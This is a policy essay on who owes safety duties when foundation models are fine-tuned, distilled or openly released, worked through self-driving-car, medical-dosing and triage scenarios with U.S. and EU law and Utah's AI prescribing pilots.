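Suppose two carmakers adapt the same Alpamayo model. Carmaker A sells 40,000 cars to the public, and Carmaker B builds 800 robotaxis for a taxi company. Each trains the model further on its own footage and distils a smaller version for its cars. The original model learned partly from driving data from countries where drivers may pass a stopped school bus, so it treats a stopped school bus as an ordinary bus at a stop. Both smaller models inherit the mistake. In September, cars of both makes start slowing down for American school buses, waiting a few seconds and driving round them.

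#### Who could notice

The school district would probably notice the violations first. In Austin, cameras on the buses record any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, whatever its make. According to the Reuters report, the district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. But a district that saw two makes of car commit the same violation would have no reason to suspect a common cause, because nothing on the outside of a car identifies the foundation model its driving system was built on.

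Each carmaker can trace the fault part of the way. Engineers at Carmaker A replay the recording and see their own model make the mistake. They then run the same clip through their copy of the original Alpamayo weights, which doesn't require NVIDIA's help. If the original model also plans to pass the bus, their own training didn't introduce the fault. Alpamayo's written explanation may help, for instance if it describes the bus as parked, but a model's explanation doesn't always match what caused its action.

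At that point Carmaker A knows the fault is in the shared model and can guess that competitors have it too. It has no obvious commercial reason to tell them. NVIDIA runs a public forum for Alpamayo developers, but a carmaker facing lawsuits is unlikely to post its findings there.

NHTSA is best placed to connect the two cases if it knows which foundation model each car's driving system was built on. Its recall form already has spaces for a component's manufacturer and the supplier's details. Waymo reasonably left them blank, since it had made the software itself. If carmakers had to use those spaces to name the foundation model behind a driving system, an official could find two recalls with the same origin in a few minutes.

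#### Who may change the software, and who must test it

Both carmakers may change their software as they like. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reproduces the licence for Alpamayo, which lets users deal in the model "without restriction". NVIDIA may correct the original model, but each carmaker would then have to distil a new version from it and install that.

That could take months, so both carmakers should first add a rule to the on-board check that keeps the car still while the bus's lights are flashing. Carmaker B can install the rule on 800 taxis within days, but Carmaker A has to reach 40,000 owners, some of whom will put off the update.

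Each carmaker has to test its own correction, because the cars have different cameras and distilled models. Where UN Regulation 156 applies, the manufacturer must also determine whether the change affects anything the authorities have approved. NVIDIA's models plan 6.4 seconds ahead, and one common test compares a single plan with what happened next in a recording. A car that slows correctly for the bus would pass that test even if it drove off ten seconds later, when it should still be waiting, so engineers need a simulation that keeps running while the car waits.

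To be 95% confident that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a carmaker needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 simulated scenes of every kind, which is a sensible test of general driving but can't establish much about one rare situation.

#### What NVIDIA would owe

Under the licence, NVIDIA would owe the carmakers almost nothing. NVIDIA supplies the model "as is", disclaims liability even for defects that nobody could have discovered, and makes users responsible for investigating what they download. The licence contains no promise to warn users or update the model. Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said the company will support its driving models for the long term, but a carmaker that wants to rely on this should get the commitment in a contract. The disclaimer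 would not settle a claim by the family of a child hurt by one of the cars.

NVIDIA could also argue that its model was sound, since the company tells carmakers to adapt Alpamayo to regional driving policies and stopping for school buses is a regional rule. The argument is fair if NVIDIA's documents make clear that the model doesn't account for the rule. It is much weaker if they describe the model as ready for American roads, or if NVIDIA's engineers helped to build the car's driving system.

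The American rule on shared parts probably wouldn't apply to the foundation model. Waymo's filing treats driving software as equipment, so software can be recalled. But each carmaker made the model that runs in its own cars, and the foundation model used to train it never left the data centre. A regulator would have to broaden the definition of a part to include a model used only for training.

Even so, once NVIDIA had a credible report, it could do several useful things with little effort. It could warn the carmakers it knows and put a notice on the download page. Users must log in and accept terms before downloading the weights, so NVIDIA can at least identify the accounts, although the licence also lets users pass copies on. NVIDIA could also publish simulated scenes that reproduce the mistake, so that every carmaker could test its own version. These scenes may be more useful than a corrected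 model, because a distilled model can lose the fault or keep it in a slightly different form. As long as NVIDIA still offers the faulty version to new users, it should correct the fault or label it clearly.

NVIDIA should not have to repair the cars, because it doesn't know each car's cameras or brakes, and its correction could do more harm than the original fault. If Carmaker B ignores the warning, NVIDIA can't shut off the model, but it can tell NHTSA, which can order a recall.

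## Medical advice systems built on a foundation model

The provider of the model behind a medical advice system usually has far more control over it than NVIDIA has over the software in a car, because the provider hosts the model and can change it quickly. Medical device law places its duties on the company that offers software for a medical purpose, with little regard for who controls the model. Companies have some choice about which purposes they claim.

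### Three products that answer the same question

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has shingles and severely reduced kidney function. The usual adult treatment is 1 gram of the antiviral drug valaciclovir three times a day, but she should take 1 gram only once a day because her kidneys clear the drug slowly. At the usual dose, the drug can build up in her body and cause confusion and hallucinations.

The same foundation model might answer medical questions through three kinds of product. A patient could ask a general chatbot, which the model's provider offers and which has no information about her beyond what she types. She could ask her hospital's medical advice system, which the developer may have connected to her test results. Or her doctor could consult dosing software that a regulator has authorised as a medical device.

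In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from labels, advertising and other circumstances. In 2016 Congress exempted "clinical decision support" software that meets four criteria, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains. One criterion, set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), excludes software that analyses medical images. Another limits the exemption to software that supports health professionals, who must be able to check the basis of each recommendation. A dosing tool for pharmacists might therefore qualify for the exemption, but a system that tells patients what to take would not.

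The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as promoting innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither of the two documents issued on the day of the revision specifically mentions AI.

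Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on a product's intended purpose, as stated in the manufacturer's label, instructions and promotional material. Its recitals exclude general-purpose software, even if people use it in a healthcare setting. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale.

Under both systems, the provider of a general model can answer health questions for a huge audience without counting as a device maker. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked the chatbot about health, and that the new section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer is less convincing if the company also advertises how well its model calculates doses.

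Under these rules, providers benefit from saying little about medicine. The moral argument for duties after release is stricter, because it depends on what a provider can foresee. A provider that knows millions of people ask its model about medicines can foresee that some will act on a wrong dose. It ought to test for common dosing errors and correct the ones it finds, regardless of its disclaimer.

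### Monitoring and reporting after sale

An American device manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if the public needs urgent protection. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. It can therefore have to report a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time, whereas the crash-reporting order for vehicles doesn't cover near misses.

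Hospitals must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and deaths to both the manufacturer and the FDA, within ten working days. In the EU, manufacturers must monitor their devices throughout their life and report serious incidents within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health.

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to tell the company that trained the model. The FDA's quality rules don't apply to component makers, so they affect a model provider only through its customer. A device manufacturer must assess its suppliers and, where applicable, have their written agreement to give notice of changes that could affect the device. A small developer that buys access to a model on standard terms may struggle to get that agreement. A provider that wants to sell to device makers should offer it to all of them.

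In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the FDA should put less weight on approval before sale and more on surveillance afterwards. Lawsuits would help reveal risks until regulators know enough to write better rules. This approach suits products whose underlying model keeps changing. But if reports go only to each device's maker, five makers using the same faulty model may each investigate it alone, without the benefit of pooled reports.

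### Change plans approved in advance

A device maker that changes its software may need the FDA's permission again. An older FDA discussion paper lists changes that may require a new submission, such as those that create a new risk of significant harm or significantly affect clinical performance. Replacing the foundation model in a dosing tool could easily do both.

The FDA now lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The agency published its final guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), a plan should contain:

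- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. Some other modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

For a dosing tool, the developer might plan to adopt new versions of a hosted model as the provider releases them. Each version would have to pass a fixed set of 2,000 dosing cases, then run beside the old version for two weeks without showing its answers to doctors. According to an FDA presentation, however, a plan should identify "specific, planned modifications". The developer can specify its tests but not what the provider will change, and a new general model may behave differently in thousands of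 ways. It is unclear how far the FDA would accept a plan that consists mostly of tests.

A narrow correction to the existing version fits these plans much better, as long as the provider documents what it changed.

Even with a plan, careful validation is slow compared with the release of new models. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, seven or eight weeks apart on average. As with the school buses, showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to check each answer, that is 250 hours. Showing the same for patients with kidney disease would take another 250 hours, and so would showing it for children. A sensible developer would skip most new versions, but it can do that only if the provider lets it pin an old one for long enough.

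### How well the advice works

Tests of a model alone can badly overstate how much it helps patients. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they would normally use. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those using their normal sources.

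Participants often left out details the model needed or did not use its correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on their own. To help patients more, they would also have to get patients to supply the missing details. Only a trial with ordinary users can show whether an application does this, and the developer designs the screens and the questions.

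Results with clinicians are more encouraging. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company that runs clinics, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their decisions during the visit. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Both companies had an interest in a good result, but studying patient visits gives a better idea of real use than an exam does.

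Doctronic, an American company with an AI health assistant, compared its system with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes the company's proposal, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. One of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the clinician and the system can make the same mistake.

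Doctronic has since tested its system on real prescriptions in Utah, where the state can temporarily relax particular rules for a company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a chatbot asks about the patient's medicines and history, checks a national pharmacy database and renews the prescription if it finds no problem. It passes other cases to a doctor.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and some of their disagreements may have been about trivial points. Still, they disagreed with about one in 11 of the renewals that the system would have issued.

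### Utah's pilot with Nolla Health

Utah went further in autumn 2026, when Nolla Health began offering new prescriptions, not only renewals. Adults with mild or moderate acne can get a cream or another topical treatment through Nolla's app from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical data, and can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations.

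ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the system prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The state's own account is stricter in places. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two independent physicians to approve each early prescription. It also requires at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI before the pilot can move to the next stage. It describes the last stage as monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

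If physicians reviewed 100 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which rarely does lasting damage, but it would be far too high for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list. The state has tightened that agreement. Physicians originally had to review 250 cases in total before the system could act alone, and now they must review 250 for each group of medicines.

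#### Who carries the duties

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the application developer, Nolla, "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical harm. This restriction closes a gap that Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) identified in the earlier pilot, where Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system.

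Under the state's published rules, a licensed physician is also the prescriber of record, and the company must carry insurance or insure itself. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription. Restoring these checks is a better safeguard than returning to an older model, because it works even when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

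If Nolla builds on another company's model, that company is not a party to the agreement, so the agreement cannot directly impose duties on it. Nolla would need its own contract with the supplier to secure notice of updates, help with investigations and continued access to old versions. The agreement does limit what a supplier may see, because Nolla may share user data with technical providers only if they act "strictly on Participant's behalf" and are needed for the service. A supplier that wanted to study patients' conversations for its own safety research would have trouble meeting these conditions.

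Model updates are a weak point in any such scheme. Nolla's safety plan can change only if all the parties sign an amendment. If the plan specifies the model version, an update needs the state's consent. If it doesn't, Nolla could complete the early stages with one model and then prescribe with another that no physician has checked. Agreements like this should require a new period of full review after any change of model.

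Utah's medical licensing board has doubts about the supervision of these pilots. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern about Doctronic in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA review. The state says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves her question open.

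### Reviewing medical conversations

Content review could catch two serious dangers in medical advice: a harmful dose and a patient who intends suicide. The developer is better placed to catch the first. A provider's filter might compare each dose with the usual maximum, but 3 grams of valaciclovir a day is normal for most adults with shingles, so the filter would pass the answer that harms the 78-year-old woman. Only a check with access to her kidney results would stop it, and those are in the hospital's records.

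Suicidal intent is easier to recognise from the conversation alone, so a provider's classifier can help more, although it will also flag many patients who are in no danger. The developer or hospital still has to respond. In another of Utah's refill pilots, described by the state's Department of Commerce, a clinician steps in immediately if a patient shows signs of suicidality. Doctronic planned to have a language model review every patient interaction. In both cases, the application developer runs the content review and a doctor is available to take over.

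Confidentiality limits what the provider can do. Under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, a company that handles identifiable records for a hospital needs a contract that restricts how it uses and discloses them. HIPAA generally does not apply when a person types symptoms into a general chatbot, so the same description may have stronger legal protection in the hospital's application. The hospital may disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but its contractor may do so only to the extent their contract allows.

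Many medical customers also insist that the provider keep no data, which rules out later human review but not an automatic check. The provider can use a classifier that immediately warns the developer, and then delete the text. The developer keeps the record, and the hospital contacts the patient. The contract should specify who receives these warnings at night and what happens if nobody answers.

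### An update that misses kidney disease

A developer sells dosing software to 30 hospitals, whose doctors use it before they prescribe. The software runs on a hosted model and receives patients' test results. The FDA has authorised it as a device, with a change plan that covers new model versions. Doctors consult it on 20,000 doses a month, of which 400 are for patients with severely reduced kidney function.

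The provider announces that it will retire the old version, so the developer tests the new one. It does as well as the old version on the 2,000 cases in the plan. Forty of those cases involve kidney problems, but all forty include the words "kidney disease". In real hospital records, the only sign is often a laboratory result. The new version misses that result so often that it recommends the full dose for one in ten kidney patients. Wrong doses for these patients rise from about two a month to 40.

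#### Detection

The overall figures barely change. If pharmacists had agreed with 96% of the old version's answers, they would now agree with about 95.8%. A random 10% audit would cover 2,000 answers a month and include about four of the wrong doses, which reviewers could easily attribute to chance. Checking all 400 answers for kidney patients would take a fifth of the work and include all 40 wrong doses. After a model update, a developer should therefore concentrate its review on the patients an error would hurt most.

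An average hospital would see only one or two of these dosing errors a month. The developer can connect errors across hospitals if the hospitals report corrected doses as well as injuries. The provider sees ordinary requests and plausible answers, so it has little chance of noticing the fault first.

| Day | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer moves all 30 hospitals to the new version | The developer, under its change plan |
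| 6 | A pharmacist notices a triple dose of valaciclovir and corrects it | The hospital should tell the developer, although nobody was hurt |
| 10 | At another hospital, the woman of 78 becomes severely confused after several days on the full dose | The hospital must report a serious injury to the developer |
| 12 | The developer connects the two reports and repeats both questions on the old version, which answers correctly | The developer warns every hospital, returns to the old version and tells the provider |
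| 14 | The provider reproduces the error without the developer's instructions | The provider should warn its other medical customers and begin a correction |
| By 19 | The developer has sent its urgent report to the FDA | The developer, within five working days |

#### Warning and rollback

The first warning should tell doctors to check every dose for patients with reduced kidney function, because the developer doesn't yet know which drugs the fault affects. The developer also has to find patients who have already had wrong advice, and it can search its own logs for them even if the provider has kept no records. At 40 wrong doses a month, there would be about 16 after 12 days.

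The developer can return to the old version within hours because the provider has not yet switched it off. If the provider had retired it on day 0, the developer would have to block dosing advice for these patients or send each case to a pharmacist. Utah's rules for Nolla do this from the start, by blocking or escalating patients with organ impairment. A fixed rule in the developer's software does this better than an instruction to the model, because the next model update can't change the rule.

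The provider then has to correct the new version, and the developer has to add laboratory figures to its test cases before trying it again. If the provider cannot finish by the planned retirement date, it should postpone the date for medical customers.

#### Responsibility

The developer bears most of the responsibility. It sold the software for dosing and could have learned from any hospital pharmacist that kidney results often appear only as numbers. Its change plan allowed the update, but the developer should still have tested it better. The doctor who accepted the dose may share the blame, although much less if the software displayed the kidney result and appeared to have used it.

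The provider introduced the error, but whether it was careless depends on what it promised and what it could have known. A provider that advertised the new version for clinical work should have tested kidney dosing with realistic records. A provider of a general model has a better excuse until day 12, when it receives the developer's report. It then knows of a serious fault that probably affects other customers, and ignoring the report would make it partly responsible for the injuries that follow.

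The provider may also rely on its contract to limit its responsibility. Hogan Lovells cite *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which the licence for heart-disease software left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the software's developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters. A model provider could use similar wording to leave dosing decisions to the developer and the hospital. This defence is reasonable where a clinician actually checks each answer, but weak where the answer goes straight to a patient.

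The woman would have been worse off if she had asked a general chatbot. No pharmacist would have seen the answer, and her family might have put the confusion down to age or the shingles. The provider would have had the whole conversation and full control of the model, but no report of a problem. It could look for such faults by regularly testing the chatbot with questions written the way patients write them, including some that mention a kidney result only in passing.

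## How far the duties reach when a model is modified or openly released

In the kidney example, the developer used the provider's model unchanged, so both companies could test the same model. Many firms instead fine-tune the model or retrain an open-weight copy. If the product then harms a patient, it may be unclear whose training caused the fault. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg treat each answer as the joint product of the company that trained the model and the firm that adapted it. They conclude that a provider is generally not liable for risks that arise only from how a customer uses the model.

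The main exception is a provider that gave inadequate instructions or failed to warn of limitations it knew about. If a provider knows that its model fails to account for laboratory results and does not tell customers, it shares responsibility for the dosing tool that a customer builds.

Other exceptions also limit how far the rule protects providers. Hacker and Holweg cite cases in which manufacturers had to guard against foreseeable misuse or alteration of their products. They also cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google had to act once it knew its automatic search suggestions were defaming someone. They would apply the same principle to language models. A provider therefore can't dismiss a credible report just because the harm happened in a customer's application.

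### Rerunning the original model

To find the source of a fault, Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer, the firm that modified it is liable. If the original also gives it in a statistically significant number of cases, the provider is liable. If both firms contributed to the fault, the injured person may be able to claim the full amount from either.

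Suppose a software firm wants to build a triage program, which tells patients how urgently they need care. It fine-tunes a general model on 60,000 answers from doctors to patients. Most of the answers concern minor complaints, so the training makes the model too reassuring. The firm tests the original and fine-tuned models on 1,000 descriptions of heart attacks. The original fails to recommend an ambulance in 20 cases, and the fine-tuned model fails in 200.

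The firm's training clearly caused most of the failures. If the original's 20 failures are among the 200, the provider's model accounts for a tenth of them, and the firm and the provider could reasonably split the cost of compensation nine to one. But the average may not apply to a particular case. An expert should also put the injured patient's question to both versions many times, because the original may always have got it wrong.

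These tests require a copy of the original model, which the provider may have retired by the time a claim reaches court. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary archive of original models. Storage is feasible, since a model takes up gigabytes or terabytes. If a provider deposited no copy, a new law could let courts presume that the original model was at fault. The provider could rebut this presumption by showing its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence.

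The presumption would give providers a good reason to take part. But an archive of the leading models would be an attractive target for thieves, and the provider of a hosted model would have to preserve the model's filters and settings as well as its parameters.

### Faults that appear only in combination

Rerunning the original works well when only one part is at fault. Suppose instead that a hospital's form asks for a child's weight and sends the model only the number. The table shows how two models respond to that number and to a complete question.

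| | The form sends "weight: 44" | A parent writes "44 pounds" |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | Assumes kilograms and recommends an overdose | Gives the correct dose |
| Another company's model | Asks which unit the number is in | Gives the correct dose |

The dose is correct when the provider runs its model without the developer's form, and also when the developer keeps the form but swaps in another model. Each can therefore conclude that the other's part is to blame. Both tests are sound, but they show only that the overdose needed both the form and the provider's model.

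Responsibility is better divided according to what each company could expect of the other. If the provider's documentation explains that the model treats a number without a unit as kilograms, the developer should have sent the unit. If an update stopped the model from prompting for a missing unit, the provider should have announced the change. If neither applies, the developer should probably bear most of the responsibility, because only the developer could test the finished application.

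In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes a harder case. A hospital uses one vendor's program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Another vendor's program monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are. The first vendor then updates its program, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms were validated with the old estimates, so they may now work less well even though the monitoring program hasn't changed.

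Going back to the old version would fix the alarms but bring back the less accurate estimates. Taken separately, neither program has changed enough to count as a substantial modification under the law. The hospital connected the programs, so it should test them together before accepting an update. It can do that only if the first vendor announces the update in advance.

### When responsibility passes to the firm that modifies a model

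The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, which usually have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Another firm that makes such a change becomes the system's provider. This definition is hard to apply to a foundation model, which has no such assessment to use as a baseline.

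#### Computing power

Under the European Commission's separate guidelines for foundation models (2025), a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indication, this means the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

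The triage firm's fine-tuning is far below the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters about the same, so comparing the data is enough. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion words and the doctors' answers contain 12 million, one pass through them takes less than a millionth of the original compute. The firm would have to train on five trillion words to become the provider, even though its small change made the model miss ten times as many heart attacks.

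The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that firms should become providers this way only in exceptional cases, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The test determines only who has the AI Act's duties for the *model*, such as documenting it. The triage firm is responsible for its finished application either way.

#### Computing power and consequences

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung) cites a study of techniques for improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. New instructions or a new document library can also make a model more dangerous without any training.

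Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of how a change could affect everyone concerned. A firm would become the provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review revealed a major risk. In one of their examples, developers trained a chatbot on human feedback but left out psychological warning signs, so it sometimes gave suicidal advice. Hacker and Holweg would normally treat that as a substantial modification. The triage program is similar enough that its maker would probably become the provider of the modified model.

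They would apply the same test under the new product liability directive, which treats a firm as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. A firm that became a provider under one law would then become a manufacturer under the other. This would simplify the law, but more would depend on a review that the firm carries out itself, and a firm that wants to avoid both roles has a reason to find no major risk. Requiring the firm to test both versions on the same 1,000 cases would make a biased review less likely.

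#### Foreseeability

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, the original developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that another party's alteration caused the harm and changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would enable.

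Anyone who releases a capable general model can foresee that others will fine-tune it for medicine. If the original model is powerful enough to fall under the bill, its developer therefore remains the manufacturer of the triage model. That seems harsh when the original recommended an ambulance in 98% of cases, but the developer would have to pay only if the model was defective and the developer's own conduct was a cause of the harm.

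The three tests also give different results for larger and more hostile changes:

| Modification | Commission's test | Hacker and Holweg's test | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage firm's fine-tuning | The original company remains the provider | The firm probably becomes the provider | The original developer remains the manufacturer |
| Someone cheaply removes the safety training from open weights | The original company remains the provider | That person becomes the provider | The original developer remains the manufacturer if it should have foreseen the removal |
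| A company retrains the model with half the original computing power | That company becomes the provider | That company becomes the provider | It depends on whether the change was foreseeable and caused the harm |

The Commission's test is a reasonable way to decide who keeps the paperwork, since a small firm can apply it in minutes, but it would be a bad way to decide who compensates a patient. Evidence of how the two versions behave is more useful for that decision than any of these labels.

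#### What the original provider still owes

Some fine-tuned models never leave the provider's computers. According to the European Commission, control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The provider of a hosted model may therefore remain responsible for versions that customers create through its fine-tuning service.

Even when responsibility passes to another firm, the original company may have to help. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026 (European Commission, *Article 25*), if a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must tell that firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This duty is similar to Hacker and Holweg's exception for known limits.

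The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives providers another reason to disclaim medical use. A provider that knows its customers ignore the disclaimer should still tell them about dangerous faults, even if the Act does not require it.

### Regulating the firms that modify models

Another approach is to place safety duties directly on the firms that modify models. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examine it mainly for the EU and Britain. The best argument for it is that a regulator with power over only the provider could not stop someone else from undoing the safeguards. A provider might even set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the provider from doing.

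Direct rules would also help careful firms, which can damage a model's safeguards by accident but could test for this if they knew of the risk. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safety training.

The main argument against regulating downstream firms directly is that there are too many for regulators to inspect. The platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. During 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000. Compliance costs would also burden small companies most, and a firm that fine-tunes a hosted model may lack the access it needs to find or fix a problem.

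Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of injury from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because news reports seldom mention whether anyone had modified the model. They recommend voluntary guidance for now, and a legal duty for the original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess risk.

If harm from modified models grows, one proposal would regulate firms that modify an already regulated model, but only if they knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These firms would have to register and show that their changes are safe or that they have controlled the danger.

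This narrow approach is sensible because other laws already cover many of the remaining firms. The triage firm, for example, probably sells a medical device. The larger gap is modified models that nobody sells as a regulated product, such as an image generator that someone has removed the filters from and posted online for free.

### What a provider can do under each form of supply

A duty is only useful if the provider can carry it out, so the table shows what the original provider can do once others are using its model. It separates open-weight models that a hosting service runs for its users from those that people download, because a service running the model can see and control much more, as Partnership on AI points out.

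| How the model reaches users | Monitor | Review content | Warn | Update | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | Yes, within agreed privacy limits | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, every customer | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted by a cloud company | Partly, through reports | Only through the cloud company | Yes, directly or through the cloud company | Yes, by delivering a new version | Only through the cloud company |
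| Run on the customer's own machines | Partly, through the customer's reports | No, but the customer can | Yes, the customer | Can only offer a new version | Can end the licence but not switch off the model |
| Built into a device | Partly, through the device maker's reports | No, but the device maker can | Yes, the device maker | Can only offer a new version to the device maker | No, but the device maker may be able to |
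| Open weights, run by a hosting service | Partly, through public reports and the service | Only through the service | Yes, through the service and public notices | Can publish a new version for the service to adopt | Can ask the service to stop, but other copies remain |
| Open weights, downloaded | Partly, through public reports | No | Only by public notice | Can publish a new version | Can stop offering the model, but copies remain |

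Content review is the hardest duty to carry out at a distance because it requires access to the traffic. A provider can give some kind of warning in every case in the table, although a public notice reaches only those who look for it. Where the table shows that another company has the power to act, the provider's duty should be to tell that company what it needs to know.

A hosting service that runs an open model can monitor its use and suspend accounts. If the service only offers the model file for download, it can respond to complaints by removing the file or making it harder to find. According to Partnership on AI, such enforcement depends on user accounts, so it works better against people who upload dangerous versions than against those who download them.

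### After the weights are public

Suppose the model that confuses pounds with kilograms has open weights. Its provider can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but it can keep a contact address for problem reports, follow the forums where developers discuss the model, and post a warning on the model's download pages. It can also publish a corrected version and stop offering the faulty one. Partnership on AI recommends deciding in advance when to stop hosting a model or change its licence.

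These duties are light, and no provider should escape them by calling its model open. But a notice may never reach a firm that downloaded the model two years ago. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary register of modified models, which could help if it included contact details. A firm that sells a medical adviser built on a modified model would benefit from joining because it would hear about faults in the original.

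European law relaxes a duty that still works after open release. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from giving developers the documentation it otherwise requires, on the grounds that such models are already transparent because their weights, architecture and usage information are public. This reasoning is weak for faults, because nobody can find a unit error by looking at billions of weights, and a developer who doesn't know about the error may not think to test for it. Providers could publish a short list of known faults with very little effort.

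The European Commission does not apply the exemption to models with systemic risk, or to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large users to pay. A licence may still restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source tools from the written agreement required between component suppliers and makers of high-risk systems, but it does not exempt general-purpose models. A company that releases its model openly could therefore be excused from documenting it for developers in general and still need a written agreement with each developer who uses it in a high-risk system, such as a medical adviser. Because the company can't negotiate with developers it doesn't know about, it would probably have to put the terms in its licence.

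### A higher standard for release

How much more testing a model needs when its provider gives up the power to correct it depends on how long faulty copies stay in use. The expected number of dangerous answers is roughly

*H* = *r* × *n* × *T*

where *r* is the share of answers that are dangerously wrong, *n* is the number of answers a month, and *T* is the average number of months before a copy is corrected.

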